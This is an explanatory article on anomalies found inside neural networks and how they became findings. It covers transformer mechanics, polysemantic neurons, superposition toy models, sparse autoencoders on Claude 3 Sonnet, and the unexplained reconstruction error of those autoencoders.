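# Anomalies in neural network internals that later became major findings

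## What does a reader need to know about the inside of a neural network?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers it multiplies by, adjusting them step by step to improve the outputs. A large language model has billions of these numbers. The trained network may work very well, but training doesn't produce an explanation of how it works. Interpretability researchers try to find one by examining what the network computes between input and output.

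Researchers who study the inside of neural networks keep finding things they cannot explain, such as a component that responds to inputs with nothing in common, or one number that is far larger than its neighbours on almost any input. An anomaly here is an observation about a network's internals that the researchers who reported it could not explain with the theory they had. Some anomalies later became central findings about how networks work. Most of the well-known ones concern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and it is hard to see why they looked strange without knowing how a transformer works.

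### Neurons, activations and dimensions

An activation is a single number that a network computes for a given input. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next.

A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. In the original transformer, this function replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged.

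A transformer also keeps a list of numbers for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer, and each position in the list is a dimension. If hidden states are 768 numbers long, the 300th number belongs to the same dimension for every token in every sentence.

Papers use "neuron" and related terms inconsistently. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves "neuron" for a value that has just come out of a non-linear function and uses "dimension" or "unit" for everything else. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) applies "neuron" to the coordinates of any internal representation, and other authors call a dimension of the hidden state a "channel". The stricter usage is worth keeping because the non-linear function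 acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to hope that each neuron has a single meaning. There is much less reason to expect that of a dimension in the hidden state.

### One token's way through a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is a later example. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it in four sizes, from 12 layers and 768 dimensions to 48 layers and 1,600 dimensions (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019).

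The model's task is to predict the next token. A look-up table first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest version of the model), and the model adds information about the token's position. The result is the first hidden state, which then goes through the layers in order. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block.

The attention block moves information between tokens. It contains several heads, which work in parallel and have their own weights. For the token at hand, a head computes a short list of numbers called a query. For every token it can draw on, it computes two more short lists, a key and a value. To score a token, the head multiplies query and key number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the lists' length. A function called softmax then turns the scores s into attention weights a:

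aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages the values using these weights, and a final multiplication converts the average back to 768 numbers.

The weights sum to one whatever the scores are. If one token's weight goes down, another's has to go up, and they can't all be zero. So softmax offers no direct way to switch a head off on a sentence where none of the available tokens is relevant to it. A large weight need not mean a large effect, though. Ferrando and colleagues point out that attention weights alone leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, and a token whose value vector is close to zero contributes little even at a weight of 0.9.

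The feed-forward block, by contrast, handles each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to produce a layer of neurons, usually about four times as many as the hidden state has dimensions. It then applies the non-linear function and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original size. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for non-specialists, feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters.

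Neither block replaces the hidden state. Each one adds its output to it:

h′ = h + F(Norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state before the block, h′ the hidden state after it, F the attention or feed-forward computation, and Norm a rescaling step. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every entry in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). Another softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

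*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no computation itself, and all blocks exchange information through it. Whatever a block adds stays there unless a later block adds its negative. The stream also has few dimensions for the number of neurons that communicate through it. By the paper's count, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers.

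Their framework also implies that the individual dimensions of the stream are arbitrary. Every block multiplies the stream by a full matrix on the way in and by another on the way out, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate all the matrices to match, and get the same model with different coordinates. Interpretability researchers say that such a space has no privileged basis. If the model represents a feature, meaning some property of the input, as a direction picked without regard to the coordinates, that direction spreads over all of them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, put the expected share of each coordinate at roughly 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions, that is under 4 per cent of the feature's size. One fixed dimension with enormous values is therefore puzzling, since the theory gives no reason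 for it to stand out.

### Normalisation, and where it sits

The Norm in the formula keeps the input of each block at a standard size, which makes training more stable. The original transformer used LayerNorm. For each token it subtracts the mean of the hidden state, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and a learned shift to every dimension. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean did little, and dropped it. Their version, RMSNorm, is

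RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · hᵢ / √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

where gᵢ is a learned scale for dimension i. It performed about as well as LayerNorm across their tests and cut running time by between 7 and 64 per cent, depending on the model. Llama, Mistral and Qwen, three widely used families of open models, all use it, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

Multiplying the whole hidden state by ten leaves the output of RMSNorm unchanged, because the divisor also grows tenfold. But a single very large value increases the divisor and so shrinks the other values in the output. For example, if a hidden state has four dimensions with values 100, 1, 1 and 1, and the learned scales are all one, the divisor is about 50 and the output is roughly 2, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. The first value still dominates, though it is no longer large in absolute terms, and the other three are close to zero.

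The position of the normalisation step also matters. In the formula above it comes before the block, which is called pre-norm. The original transformer had it after the addition, h′ = Norm(h + F(h)), which is called post-norm. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed why most designers moved it in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*. At the start of training, post-norm produces large gradients (the values used to adjust each weight) near the output, so engineers have to begin with tiny steps and increase them slowly, a process called warm-up. On a German-to-English translation task, the post-norm model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, without warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-norm models reached comparable results without warm-up.

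As a side effect, pre-norm can let an extreme value that an early block adds to the running sum survive through dozens of layers. Post-norm rescales the sum itself after every block, while pre-norm rescales only the copy that goes into each block and leaves the sum at its original scale until the end of the network.

### BERT-style and GPT-style models

Many early observations come from BERT, which Google released in 2018, and many later ones come from GPT-2 and its successors. The two kinds of model differ in ways that affect what counts as an anomaly.

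*BERT* (2018) introduced a model of the same name, which is trained by hiding 15 per cent of the tokens in a passage and having the model fill them in. Words on both sides of a gap help with this, so every token can draw on every other. BERT is a post-norm model. Its input also contains two special tokens that are not words. CLS opens every sequence, and its final hidden state serves as a summary for classifying text. SEP marks the end of each sentence or passage. The base version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), an early study of those heads, found that the special tokens play an important part in their attention.

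GPT-style models predict the next token, so a token must not draw on anything that comes after it. A causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. The first token can therefore draw only on itself, with a weight of one, so its hidden state is the same whatever follows. It is also the only token that every position in the text can draw on. GPT-2 moved normalisation to the input of each block, an arrangement called pre-norm that is now standard in models of this kind. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) notes that the basic design has stayed remarkably consistent across most major language models.

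### Ablation, perplexity and quantisation

To find out whether a component matters, researchers use ablation, which means removing the component or fixing its output to see how the network's behaviour changes. The simplest way is to set an activation to zero. Researchers can also replace it with its average over many inputs, its value on a different input, or its value when the input is noisy. The choice can affect the result. Zeros and noise may push the network into states that never occur in normal use, as Ferrando and colleagues warn, and then the damage is poor evidence of what the component normally does. A small effect is also ambiguous, because later components sometimes compensate for the missing one.

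For language models the usual yardstick of damage is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Lower is better. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, the smallest GPT-2 scored 29.41 and the largest 18.34. If perplexity barely moves after an ablation, the component did little for that text, or something else made up for it.

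Quantisation means storing a network's numbers with fewer bits, to save memory and time. The common method finds the largest absolute value in a group of numbers and divides the range up to it into equal steps. With 8 bits, there are 127 steps on either side of zero. If the values lie between −1 and 1, each step is about 0.008 wide, which is fine enough for most purposes. If a single value of 100 is added to the group, the steps become about 0.79 wide, and every value between about −0.39 and 0.39 rounds to zero. A few large numbers that had been a curiosity therefore became an engineering problem. *LLM.int8()* (2022) addressed it by multiplying the dimensions with very large values in 16 bits and the rest in 8.

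How much error outliers still cause depends on the number format. Recent 4-bit formats give every block of 16 or 32 numbers its own scale, so an outlier can make the scale too coarse only for the other numbers in its block. *Four Over Six* (2025) found that these formats store the outliers themselves with almost no error, and that most of the remaining error comes from values close to the largest in their block. *Diagnosing FP4 inference* (2026), however, repeats the established view that rare outliers dominate the error at low precision, citing work from 2022 and 2023.

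### When an anomaly becomes a finding

An anomaly has become a finding when researchers reported it without an adequate explanation, they or others later proposed a mechanism, and an experiment supported that mechanism. The experiment could involve intervening on a trained network or retraining it with one thing changed.

The third condition matters most, since a plausible story is easy to find once the observation is known. Ablating an odd component in a finished network can show what the component does there, but it reveals little about why training produced it. Finding that out usually requires changing the suspected cause and training again. Even then, the explanation is only "supported", because if the anomaly disappears, the suspected cause was needed, but other factors may also have contributed.

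Elhage, Lasenby and Olah came close to explaining the large dimensions. Their experiments gave evidence against two possible causes, LayerNorm and rounding error, which left Adam, the optimiser that computes the weight updates during training. They named Adam as the cause only tentatively, because they had not trained a comparison model without it. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, covers that comparison.

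The report has four main cases. Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, such as cats and cars in an example from Bereska and Gavves. Attention sinks are tokens that draw a large share of attention even though their content is irrelevant. Outlier dimensions have unusually large values for most tokens, while massive activations are extreme values at a fixed dimension that occur on only a few tokens.

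## Why do single neurons respond to unrelated things?

Researchers first found polysemantic neurons in networks that classify photographs. To find out what a neuron did, they ran many images through the network and looked at which ones activated the neuron most. If all of those images showed wheels, they called the neuron a wheel detector. This practice assumes that each neuron stands for one thing, which turned out to be wrong for some neurons.

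### The first reports

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested the assumption that information lies in individual neurons. They picked the images that produced the highest activations for single neurons in a layer, then did the same for random directions, which are sums of all the neurons in the layer with randomly chosen weights. They tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits and on AlexNet, which classifies photographs. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a single neuron. In the digit network, for example, both methods found sets of digits that shared a round stroke. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons. They compared the images only by eye, and they did not explain how the information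 is arranged in that space.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) replaced visual judgment with a score for how closely the parts of an image that activate a unit match the parts that show a given concept. Randomly rotating the representation lowered the scores significantly in both networks, whereas it would have left them unchanged if every direction were equally meaningful. Single neurons therefore match concepts better than random directions do, at least on average, which made the neurons that respond to unrelated things harder to explain.

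Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, came across such exceptions while improving a method for drawing what a neuron responds to. The method starts from an image and changes its pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Random starts often produced jumbled fragments of different pictures. Nguyen and colleagues instead grouped the images that activated a neuron, averaged 15 similar images from each group, and started from each average. For neurons in the output layer, this gave different views of one concept. For the "grocery store" neuron, for example, the views were rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront.

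Two layers further back, the visualisation of one neuron looked like something between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 images that activated it most also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that their grouping might have failed to separate the different kinds of image, or that the neuron might combine several concepts, because neurons before the output layer help to recognise many classes at once. They tried two other visualisation methods, but these didn't settle the question, and they left it to future research. They also suggested that the neuron might simply detect "something underwater", in which case it would have a single meaning.

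*Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) shows a neuron that is much harder to explain with a single idea. Olah and colleagues generated several images per neuron in GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier, and rewarded differences between the images. One neuron's images all showed balls of different kinds, but another's showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues wrote that some neurons represent "strange mixtures of ideas" and that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. They admitted that they had almost no clue how to find meaningful directions to use instead, or whether any existed.

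*Zoom In* (2020), the introductory essay in a series on the connections between neurons, named these units polysemantic neurons. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a typical one, which activates on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. As far as anyone can tell, cats and cars share no underlying property that the neuron could be detecting.

Language models have such neurons too. Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 recognisable patterns on average, according to the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, show a neuron in GPT-2 Medium that reacts to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. They also credit Nguyen and Olah with perhaps the first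 explicit reports of such neurons in image classifiers.

### Words with several meanings

Researchers studying word meanings had meanwhile found part of the answer. A word such as "tie" has only one embedding, or list of numbers, for all its senses. Arora and colleagues (2018) proved that, under a certain statistical model of text, this embedding is approximately a weighted sum of one vector per sense, with larger weights for more frequent senses (recounted in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

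Sparse coding can recover the separate meanings combined in a word's embedding. It finds a large set of directions such that every embedding is close to a sum of just a few of them. For "tie", the main directions lie close to words for clothing and words for competition records, as Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*.

A word's several meanings explain why its representation mixes unrelated things, but researchers still had to explain why training would make a single neuron respond to both cats and cars.

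### A network small enough to inspect completely

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a network has more features to represent than it has dimensions. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with m. A network can therefore represent far more than m features by using these nearly perpendicular directions, an arrangement called superposition. The features then interfere with one another, because an active feature also registers faintly along the directions of others.

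Earlier papers had speculated about this. To find out whether training would actually produce it, Elhage and colleagues built a network so small that they could inspect every weight. The input is a list x of n numbers, one for the strength of each feature. The network has to compress the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

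W is a matrix of learned weights, Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of n learned constants called biases. ReLU is the non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The i-th column of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction the network uses for feature i. Each entry of WᵀW is a dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which measures the overlap between the directions for features i and j.

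Elhage and colleagues used artificial data because nobody knows the true features of a real network. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. They argue that real features are sparse as well: most positions in a photograph do not contain a dog's head, and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King. Features also differ in how useful they are, so each has an importance Iᵢ, and training minimises a weighted error:

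L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In the first experiment, the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network gave the five most important features a dimension each and dropped the other 15. A version without the ReLU did the same at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, the network represented more features as they became sparser. It first added less important features, often in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. At the highest sparsity, no feature had a dimension to itself. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved much the same way.

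### Why packing pays only for sparse features

The loss explains the difference that the ReLU makes. Without it, the loss behaves like a sum of two parts:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first part of the loss falls when the network represents a feature with a direction of length one. The second part, interference, rises whenever two features' directions overlap, whether positively or negatively. Once all dimensions are in use, representing another feature raises interference by at least as much as it lowers the first part, so the best solution is to leave it out.

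With the ReLU, the loss for an input with a single active feature at full strength becomes

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

Negative overlap now causes no error, because the ReLU sets it to zero. A sufficiently negative bias can also cancel a small positive overlap. The remaining errors come from inputs in which several features are active together, and these inputs become rare as sparsity rises.

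Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p, independently of the other. The network can store one feature and always output 0 for the other, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it can store both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and decode a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. This fails only when both are active, because they cancel out and the network outputs 0 for both, giving an expected squared error of 2p². If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, dropping one gives an expected error of 0.05, while storing both gives 0.005.

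On this comparison, packing gives less error whenever p is below one half. A better guess for the dropped feature is its average, p, which reduces the error from dropping it to p(1 − p) and lowers the threshold to one third. In either case, packing needs the non-linear readout, because the best linear readout of h accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

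Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size while varying how sparse both features were and how important the second was, from a tenth to ten times as important as the first. The networks switched abruptly between dropping a feature, packing it into the same dimension as the other, and giving it the dimension to itself. The researchers compare this to a phase change in physics, such as ice melting. There may be another outcome, though. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for a version without biases and found that two important features that are often active can end up pointing in the same direction, so the network can't distinguish them.

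### Five features in two dimensions

The same principle applies with more features. With five features in two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represents two features at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represents four, as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

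In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If they have length one, their overlap is cos 72°, or 0.309. Directions that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.809. Suppose that only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, and that every bias is −0.309:

| Step | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
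| WᵀWx | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| After adding the bias | 0.691 | 0 | −1.118 | −1.118 | 0 |
| After the ReLU | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the interference is gone, and 0.691 of the true signal is left. Trained networks make up for the loss by lengthening their feature directions. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, a feature of strength 1 comes back as exactly 1. Weaker features still come back too weak because the bias subtracts the same amount from all of them, so a feature of strength 0.5 comes back as about 0.28. Training has to balance these errors, and it ends up with a bias that is only slightly negative.

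The pentagon fails when two features that are not neighbours are active together. Suppose features 1 and 3 both have strength 1, with the original lengths and biases. Each reduces the other to 0.191, which the bias and the ReLU turn into zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.309 from each, and 0.309 remains after the bias. The network therefore outputs zero for both active features and 0.309 for an inactive one. Elhage and colleagues found the regular pentagon with features that are active 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 20 per cent of inputs have exactly one active feature and only about 2 per cent have two or more, so the errors are rare enough to be worth it.

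In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed other shapes, including triangles, tetrahedra and, over a wide range of sparsity, opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry almost too elegant to be true and suspected that some of it was specific to their model. Later work by Shi and colleagues partly supports this suspicion. They report that toy models with a different loss or with correlated features form other arrangements, such as large blocks, clusters and cycles.

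### From shared directions to polysemantic neurons

The model so far has no polysemantic neurons, because its hidden numbers, like the residual stream, have no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a second ReLU, h = ReLU(Wx), which turns the m hidden numbers into neurons in the strict sense. They trained this version with ten features and five neurons. For each setting, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

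When features were active at least half of the time, each of the five neurons represented a single feature. When they were active between 20 and 50 per cent of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron, and the next three shared the remaining two. At 5 to 8 per cent, the five neurons represented eight features, and all five were polysemantic. Feature sparsity alone can therefore produce neurons that represent one feature, neurons that represent several, or both in the same network. That would explain why many neurons in the photograph classifiers had a clear meaning and some did not.

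The model also helps explain why unrelated features can share a neuron. Features that never occur together can share space with little interference, and the trained networks tended to place them in opposite directions. Features that often occur together ended up at right angles where there was room. A neuron that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars fits this pattern if photographs seldom show both.

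One weakness of the set-up was that the task didn't require the second ReLU, and networks with enough freedom learned to bypass it. Elhage and colleagues then trained networks to output the absolute value of every input feature, which does require a ReLU. These networks also used superposition, so they could compute with packed features as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues still thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

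### Dictionary learning as a test

If superposition is the right explanation, a hidden state in a real model should be a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set. It should then be possible to recover those directions from the activations alone, much as Arora and colleagues had recovered word senses. Techniques for this go by the name of dictionary learning, and the one that interpretability researchers mostly use is the sparse autoencoder. It is a small network with its own training, and it rewrites a hidden state h in two steps:

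fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

ĥ = d₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, the vectors eᵢ and dᵢ are learned directions for detecting the feature and for writing it back, and cᵢ and d₀ are biases. Training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ |dᵢ|

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises activity so that only a few features are active for any one token. λ sets the balance between the two.

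In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on a one-layer transformer and obtained features that each had a single clear meaning. Many doubted that it would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues tried it on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in commercial use. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on hidden states from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use.

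One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another feature responded to errors in computer code. It was active on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.

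Templeton and colleagues also fixed the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised the code-error feature in a program without errors, the model produced an error message. When they pushed the feature far below zero in a program with an error, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the error. Raising a third feature, which was active on functions that add numbers, made the model report that a function which multiplies 1 by 2 returns 3.

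They also compared features with neurons. For 82 per cent of a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the autoencoder had not simply rediscovered individual neurons. They examined 50 random features and 50 random neurons, and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. To check this on a larger sample, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, write an explanation for each of 100 features and 100 neurons and use it to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features.

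This broadly fits superposition, which predicts that single neurons will be hard to interpret even when directions are interpretable. The comparison is indirect, because the directions are in the residual stream and the neurons are in the feed-forward blocks that add to it. The interventions show that the model uses at least the directions the researchers tried. But the experiment is an incomplete test of superposition. The researchers chose the size of the dictionary, so the count of millions of features partly reflects that choice, and the reconstruction leaves out part of each hidden state. The experiment also doesn't show that a shortage of dimensions causes neurons to respond to unrelated things, because the researchers did not retrain the model with a different number of dimensions.

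### Other routes to a mixed neuron

The simplest alternative explanation doesn't require a shortage of neurons. If two features lie exactly along two neurons, each neuron has one meaning. If both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features at about 0.71 of the original strength. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating them back gives each neuron one meaning again. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition without reference to neurons. Their definition requires that feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. The rotated features don't meet this definition because their directions don't overlap, even though both neurons are polysemantic.

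Rotation, where features don't line up with individual dimensions, is most plausible in a space with no privileged basis, such as the residual stream. It could also occur in a layer of neurons, even though the neurons apply a non-linear function.

In work summarised by Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) described a second way that neurons can come to respond to unrelated features. They studied networks with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had its own neuron. Training starts from random weights, so two features may by chance start closest to the same neuron. A penalty that favours sparse activations, or noise during training, can then strengthen this arrangement. Lecomte and colleagues proved this for simplified settings and observed it in trained networks. If it is common in large models, having enough neurons for every feature would not by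 itself eliminate polysemantic neurons.

In the third account, features also share neurons, but the explanation starts from what a network computes. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) proposes that each feature has a code, a set of neurons that all perform the same small computation. Suppose a network has to detect that inputs 3 and 6 are both on, and the code for this feature consists of neurons 4 and 10. Both neurons receive both inputs and compute ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is above zero only if both inputs are on. Another feature might use neurons 4 and 7. Neuron 4 is then polysemantic, but neurons 10 and 7 still distinguish the two features.

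Adler and colleagues trained small networks, most of them with a single hidden layer, on logical formulas and found such codes far more often than chance would produce. For some of these networks, they could read the whole computation from the signs of the weights, without recording activations or training an autoencoder. Accuracy broke down as the formulas grew, which they attribute to a limit on how many codes fit into a layer before they overlap too much. They present the theory as a reframing of superposition, and it is consistent with superposition in that features whose codes share few neurons have nearly perpendicular directions. The theory adds an account of how the network computes a feature from earlier ones. So far the evidence comes from logical formulas and a one-dimensional imitation of a vision task.

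Black and colleagues raise a different objection, to the idea that direction alone carries meaning. They took the activations that a photograph of a cougar produced in one layer and scaled them up without changing their direction, and the classifier's answer changed from cougar to cheetah. If direction alone carried the meaning, the answer should have stayed the same. They propose describing a network by regions of activation space instead, within each of which the network behaves as a linear function. They also grant that directions have already helped researchers understand some circuits, and that regions are far harder to reason about.

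### What the 2026 papers accept

The toy model now has a firm mathematical basis. Ivanitskiy and colleagues take the formula ReLU(WᵀWx + b), let each feature be either on or off, and ask when the output is above zero for exactly the features that are on. If the active features are selected at random, this works with high probability for up to roughly m / log n of them, where m is the number of dimensions and n the number of features. The feature directions have to be spread evenly and overlap little. The limit drops to roughly the square root of m if the formula has to work for every possible selection. Both results need biases close to a small negative constant, which training also produces in the toy models.

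The limits apply to the number of features that are active at once. The total number can be much larger than m if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Shi and colleagues report a related result by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) for a toy model with a simpler loss, in which features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare large values, so sparse features can easily exceed 3.

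In their survey, Shi and colleagues are more cautious about trained networks. They accept that toy models establish a trade-off between capacity and interference, and that superposition can produce polysemantic neurons. But they do not infer superposition from a polysemantic neuron, because rotation and accidents of training also produce such neurons. They add that the top examples for random directions can also look coherent, so even the observation that a neuron has several meanings needs care. By their account, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

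The most direct evidence that a shortage of neurons matters comes from an experiment that increased their number. Kong and colleagues (2026) split a network's neurons into more neurons with fewer connections each, while keeping the total number of non-zero weights the same. On logical tasks, measures of polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, with the largest gains where each original neuron had represented the most features. The same change made image classifiers more accurate. The shortage of neurons was therefore at least part of the cause of polysemanticity in these networks.

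## What did superposition leave unexplained?

In practice, a sparse autoencoder never copies a hidden state exactly. The reconstruction error is the difference between the hidden state h and its copy ĥ:

e = h − ĥ

Researchers call this error "dark matter". If it consists of features that the autoencoder has not learned, a larger autoencoder should learn them. But some of the error may not be a sum of a few directions, and superposition would then be an incomplete account of what the model represents.

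The usual measure of its size is the share of variance unexplained, which compares the average squared length of e with how much the hidden states vary. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, so up to 35 per cent was missing. Larger dictionaries do better, but with diminishing returns. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that the best-fitting curve for the error needed a constant term, which suggests that some error would remain at any dictionary size. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to study that remainder. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give their fit as

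unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of features in the dictionary. The formula gives about 31 per cent for 16,384 features and about 22 per cent for a million. The floor of 18.6 per cent is an extrapolation, since nobody has trained an infinitely large dictionary.

### Is the error worse than noise?

Even a large error would matter little if it barely changed the model's output. Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 on the smallest GPT-2 by replacing hidden states with the autoencoder's copies and, for comparison, with random points equally far from the originals. Over 2 million tokens, the copies changed next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the hidden state of only one token, so it did not come from errors accumulating across the text. Gurnee called the errors pathological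 and could not explain what caused them.

Engels and colleagues describe two follow-ups, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, that resolved part of the puzzle within months. When the follow-ups compared the reconstruction error with a step along the difference between two real hidden states, instead of a step in a random direction, the extra damage disappeared. A plausible reason is that real hidden states hardly vary in most random directions, so the model is not very sensitive to changes in those directions. The reconstruction error is still harmful, but no more so than an ordinary step of the same size between real hidden states.

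### What the error is made of

Engels and colleagues measured how much of an autoencoder's reconstruction error a linear formula could predict from the hidden state. They took public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted the formula on 150,000 hidden states and tested it on another 97,000. It accounted for 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. A second formula predicted the squared length of the error and accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of its variance.

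They had not expected the error to be so predictable. They think this is because autoencoders mostly fail to learn certain large subspaces. If the copy always lacks the part of h in some subspace, that part, which is a linear function of h, ends up in the error. Shrinkage alone would not explain the result. The copies were about 10 per cent shorter than the originals, but an error due only to shrinkage would point the same way as h, giving a cosine similarity near 1. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with h.

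Engels and colleagues use "nonlinear error" for the error that remains after subtracting the linear prediction. In the middle layers they studied, this error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, while the linear part shrank, provided the number of active features per token stayed the same. They therefore suspect that the linear part contains features still to be learned and that the nonlinear part is something else, perhaps partly introduced by the autoencoder. To test this, they trained new autoencoders on each part and found modest differences. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for the linear part, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Shi and colleagues add that the split depends on the choice of a linear predictor, so the remaining error is not necessarily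 nonlinear structure in the model.

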